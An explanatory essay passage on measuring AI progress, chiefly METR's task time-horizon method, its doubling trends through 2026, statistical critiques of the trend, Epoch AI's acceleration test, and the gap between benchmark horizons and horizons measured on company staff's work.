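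But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A model can make thousands of attempts without a laboratory or a customer, and a failed proof harms nobody. A program such as Lean can check many of the results, which gives developers a clear reward for reinforcement learning. No such program can check a doctor's treatment plan or a company's strategy, and it may take years to discover that one is bad. Skill in mathematics does not automatically transfer even to neighbouring fields. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed another model on software.

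Some of mathematics is also hard to check, because no program can certify that a question is worth asking or that an explanation is illuminating. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them could do many new things with them. That work has barely begun for the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from Alpöge's 17 million lines.

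## Software tasks: how long a task AI can complete

No single scale of difficulty runs from school mathematics to open problems. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, built one for software by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to do it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has been influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to start the campaign for slowing AI development.

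### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a trading program by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor, takes eight hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe the procedure:

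1. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t). Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.
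4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 2^(α/β).

An AI's time horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI takes, so an AI with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes. It may also always succeed at some one-hour tasks and never at others, rather than succeeding half the time at each.

A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is about a fifth as long. That ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If the curve keeps this form at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 as long as the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

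### From seven months per doubling to under four

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had one of about 50 minutes. As with Epoch AI's index, the method does not guarantee this growth.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of around three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

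In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated how long a task each of 14 models could complete. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, although the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

The same month, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Less than two months later, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these forecasts were much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

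The horizon was forty hours in September 2026. If it had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have been about five hours. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to project that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer pace, it would do so in the spring of 2027.

### A steady doubling looks slow, then fast, on tasks of one length

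Suppose β is 0.6 and someone tests each new model only on eight-hour tasks. The success rate stays below 2% until a model's horizon passes five minutes. It is 14% at a one-hour horizon, 35% at four hours, 50% at eight, 65% at 16 and 86% at 64.

The horizons that METR has measured imply the following success rates, if 0.6 is right for every model.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Implied success on eight-hour tasks |
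|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.03% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 80% |

The success rate took six years to reach 12%, then about a year and a half to reach 80%. Some of that late rise came from faster progress. If the length of task AI can complete had doubled every seven months, going from 12% to 80% would have taken more than three years. But even a steady doubling would have produced a long flat start and a steep middle in the success rate.

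Tests on one-hour tasks would have shown the same curve three doublings earlier, or 21 months earlier at the original pace. People who judge AI by tasks of different lengths can therefore disagree about whether it took off recently or long ago.

### How far the human times can be trusted

Timing people is the expensive part of the method, and the measurements are incomplete. On the longer tasks in the original set, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. In the enlarged set, METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

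Errors in these times affect the estimated horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

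At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches any horizon by only about four months. A bias that grew with task length would matter more, because it would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. To estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty rose fairly evenly over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose horizon went from 4 to 15 minutes may have improved very little.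 This is an example of Gregory Lewis's objection that equal steps on a capability scale need not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of task lengths that determined the leading models' horizons at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. One or two extra successes could move a horizon noticeably, and AI companies were training their models on these kinds of work.

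### Has the curve already begun to flatten?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted a levelling-off just as well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. They estimated that the curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

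Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve to the horizon itself, while METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, and the two methods penalise different mistakes. If a model's horizon is 100 minutes, a prediction of 90 minutes has a squared error of 100. If the horizon is 2 minutes, a prediction of 0.1 minutes has a squared error of less than 4, even though it is too low by a factor of 20. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is far larger.

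When error is measured in minutes, the few newest models account for almost all of it, and a curve fitted to minimise that error will have a lower error than one that was not. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. Their logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two, and they tested it on the same models they had used to fit it.

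Later models have far exceeded the curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling can hardly have been above six hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, published within weeks of the paper, was twice that, although its margin of error extended down to 5.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is clearly above the ceiling. Ge and colleagues said they meant only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

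They also proposed another explanation, that a model's horizon is the product of the basic language model's ability and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows a logistic curve. They estimated that the first passed its turning point in November 2024 and expected the second to do so in June 2026.

A product of several logistic curves starts out growing almost exponentially, as each curve does alone. As each one levels off, the product grows more slowly, unless a new technique contributes its own curve. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for evenly spaced turning points. On their account, the smooth exponential growth since 2019 came from a succession of techniques, each taking over as earlier ones leveled off, and it will end when no new technique follows.

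This account is hard to rule out. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown after June 2026, but few models have come out since then, and a defender could say that another technique has arrived. In that case, the account doesn't predict when the slowdown will happen, because nobody knows when the techniques will run out.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Two months after Ge and colleagues asked whether growth was slowing, Epoch AI tested whether it was accelerating on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so acceleration on the METR measure means the horizon is growing faster than exponentially.

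Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to results since 2023, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated this. This is a fairer test than measuring how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to.

Three of the measures had accelerated. The best fit for all three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it is unclear from this test whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. If it changed once, forecasts can assume a new steady doubling time, but if it is still increasing, horizons would soon become very long.

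WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not how companies have been training their models to work. Its tasks are programming tasks too, so the acceleration may depend on what companies train for as well as on the subject. But there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

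Epoch AI also cannot say that reasoning itself caused the acceleration, because over the same few months companies began using much more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer.

By autumn there was another possible explanation, that AI was speeding up AI research. METR investigated this inside Anthropic and found that capabilities had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the margin of error as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

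Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, estimates about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

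Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), by contrast, concludes that AI is not significantly accelerating AI research and development from end to end, although it is automating some parts.

### Running out of tasks at the top

A time horizon, like any score near a test's ceiling, is hard to estimate once a model succeeds at nearly every task. Most tasks in METR's original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

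If all 31 tasks took exactly eight hours and β were 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 25 of them, and one with an 80-hour horizon about 27. Luck alone moves each count by about two tasks either way, so METR could barely tell the two models apart.

In March 2026, METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which is over a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra called the benchmark nearly saturated.

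METR's update of 20 November added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check.

The update also covered work that calls for judgment, where the results were poorer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

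AI models are improving at this work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Two grades from human judges are too few to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

A benchmark of month-long tasks would also be very expensive. METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each. If they failed as often as people in the original study did on the longer tasks, about half of that work would not yield a usable completion time.

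### Much shorter horizons at work

METR knew from the beginning that its tasks were tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that success rates drop substantially when the work is judged as a whole instead of only by automatic tests.

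In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the resulting charts are badly misleading. He compares horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the horizon expected from METR's trend is 33 times the one OpenAI found on its own staff's work and 41 times the one Google found. By that trend, the best model in the world on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

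OpenAI agrees with Naam about the direction of the gap. In November, it reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

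The 46% figure also suggests that the gap at 50% success is much smaller than 133 times. If β is 0.6 here too, the figure implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a seventeenth of GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours.

Defenders of METR's trend can reply that Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates calculated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not with measured horizons. Some of the tasks that employees give an AI may also be impossible, at least as described, and this affects an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI must solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, this share of impossible tasks cuts the AI's 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length and its 50% horizon to about two thirds. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Naam discusses both objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic is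 far ahead of the two companies that published figures.

I think the best reply is that the estimate depends on whose time is counted. METR times outsiders who have never seen the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI measures tasks by how long its own researchers would need, this difference alone could account for a seventeenfold gap. METR's horizon would then be right for a newly hired contractor but far too long for an experienced employee, so a company deciding whether to replace experienced staff should use the shorter horizon.

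If the gap were constant, AI would reach each level later at work than on METR's tasks, but the doubling time would be the same. A gap of a factor of 33 would be a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If this continues, benchmarks will become a worse and worse guide to progress at work. But METR's trend predicts only a little more than one doubling in four months. That much improvement might not show up if employees gave the agents harder tasks as the agents got better, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

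The same September report announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published a follow-up about how uneven the agents' performance still was, which included the data that Naam uses. Both reports can be true, because an agent that can finish some well-defined multi-day tasks may still fail at many 15-minute tasks. Anthropic, where METR found the strongest signs of acceleration, has not published comparable figures for its staff's work, and Naam calls on it to do so.
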